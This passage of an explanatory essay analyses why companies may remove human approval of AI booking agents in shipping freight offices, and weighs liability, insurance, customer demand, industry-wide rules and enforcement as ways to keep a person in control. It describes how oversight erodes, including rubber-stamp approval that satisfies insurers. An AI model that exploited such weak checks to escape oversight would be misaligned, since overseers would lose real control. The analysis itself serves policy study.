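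If Mitchell and colleagues are right, the check could become less useful. Suppose bored and out-of-practice checkers catch only half of what they used to, so that removing them adds a risk of 0.5% instead of 1%. A company that bears the whole loss then faces an expected cost of $2.5 million, which is less than the $3 million benefit, so it drops a check it would have kept if the checkers were still good. A company can therefore lose control in two steps that each look reasonable, first neglecting its checkers and then removing them because they add little.

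### What could keep a person in control

Stricter liability raises the share of the loss that a company bears. In the example, the company keeps the check if it bears more than 60% of the loss, so the law need not make it pay for everything. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that make companies bear the cost of rare disasters. Such rules don't help much against a company that cannot pay, and they require someone to sue. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, describes AI services that could keep running, signing contracts and collecting payments after nobody can trace their owners. Fagan also points out that every corporation today relies on managers' discretion, because some events are unforeseeable, so ownerless companies are not yet a practical obstacle to lawsuits.

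Insurers can cover losses that a company cannot pay, and they can learn about risks that no single company sees. If the company in the example dropped its check, it would expect about one extra accident a century, but an insurer with 100 such clients would expect about one a year if they all did the same. If the insurer covered the whole loss and charged a client without a check $5 million more, the client would keep the check.

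But if the insurer charged everyone the same, a client would bear none of the loss and drop the check even sooner. Insurance therefore protects human oversight only when the insurer can tell whether the oversight is real. If the insurer asks only whether a person approves each booking, a client can easily meet that requirement by having a tired employee click "approve". A premium can still change behaviour, as the Swedish shipping companies' answers about monitoring fatigue suggested. An insurer that covers only capped liability has little reason to care about damage above the cap.

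Customers may pay for reliability. If dropping the check cost the company $1 million of business instead of gaining it that much, the benefit of dropping it would shrink to $1 million, and the company would keep the check even if it bore only 40% of the loss. Bozeman argues that the companies that best combine AI with human expertise will lead. He has an interest in saying this because he sells that combination, but a drug company with a refrigerated shipment might well agree.

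Most customers can see the price and arrival date, but not who checked the booking. A retailer with one container of chairs has little reason to pay to prevent a $500 million disaster that would mostly harm other people. Customers are most willing to pay for reliability when they suffer the failure directly and can tell which supplier caused it, as with late deliveries. Their demand for reliability protects much less against rare accidents that hurt strangers.

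Rules that bind all rivals deal with competition more directly. If every company must keep the check, no company loses business to a faster rival by obeying, and the total cost of the rule may be small. The layoff model leads to a similar conclusion, because its tax works only if every company pays it. The rule therefore has to cover all the companies that compete with each other. A coast-wide labour contract covers the terminals that compete most closely, but a shipowner who dislikes one flag state's rules can register with another.

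Someone also has to enforce the rule. In the example, a company that bears only 20% of the loss gains $2 million a year by cheating while its rivals obey. If inspectors catch one cheat in five each year, the fine has to exceed $10 million to deter cheating. Inspectors can easily count employees, but testing whether those employees are paying attention is much harder.

Another objection is that removing a human check is sometimes safer, because people introduce errors as well as catch them. Suppose an agent makes one mistake in every 1,000 bookings. If a hurried approver catches half of those mistakes but wrongly changes two correct bookings in every 1,000, the average rises to 2.5 mistakes per 1,000. As agents improve, approvers have fewer mistakes to catch but may make just as many bad corrections.

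This is a good argument against having a person approve every booking, but a weaker one against human control in general. Mistakes vary in severity, and one container of wrongly declared chemicals can do more damage than thousands of wrong prices. An agent can also make many errors at once if the same fault affects every booking it handles. A person who can notice the pattern and stop the system may be worth keeping, even if having that person check each booking would do harm.

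### How well shipping fits the argument

Shipping meets several of the argument's assumptions. Customers buy largely on price, owners bear only part of the damage from a major accident, and people who monitor reliable machines get worse at it. But shipping does not meet the assumption that automation quickly makes manual rivals uncompetitive, at least for cranes, because automated terminals have often been slower and taken many years to repay their cost. Competing companies have also not always been free to drop their workers, because laws and contracts have bound many of these companies at once.

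Freight offices fit the argument better than ships or terminals. The software is cheap and fast, and a company can change it without rebuilding a yard or persuading a flag state. Most mistakes there also cost little, so giving up human approval is easier to justify and does less harm. The exceptions are decisions that affect the ship, such as accepting dangerous cargo, where a mistake can endanger the crew.
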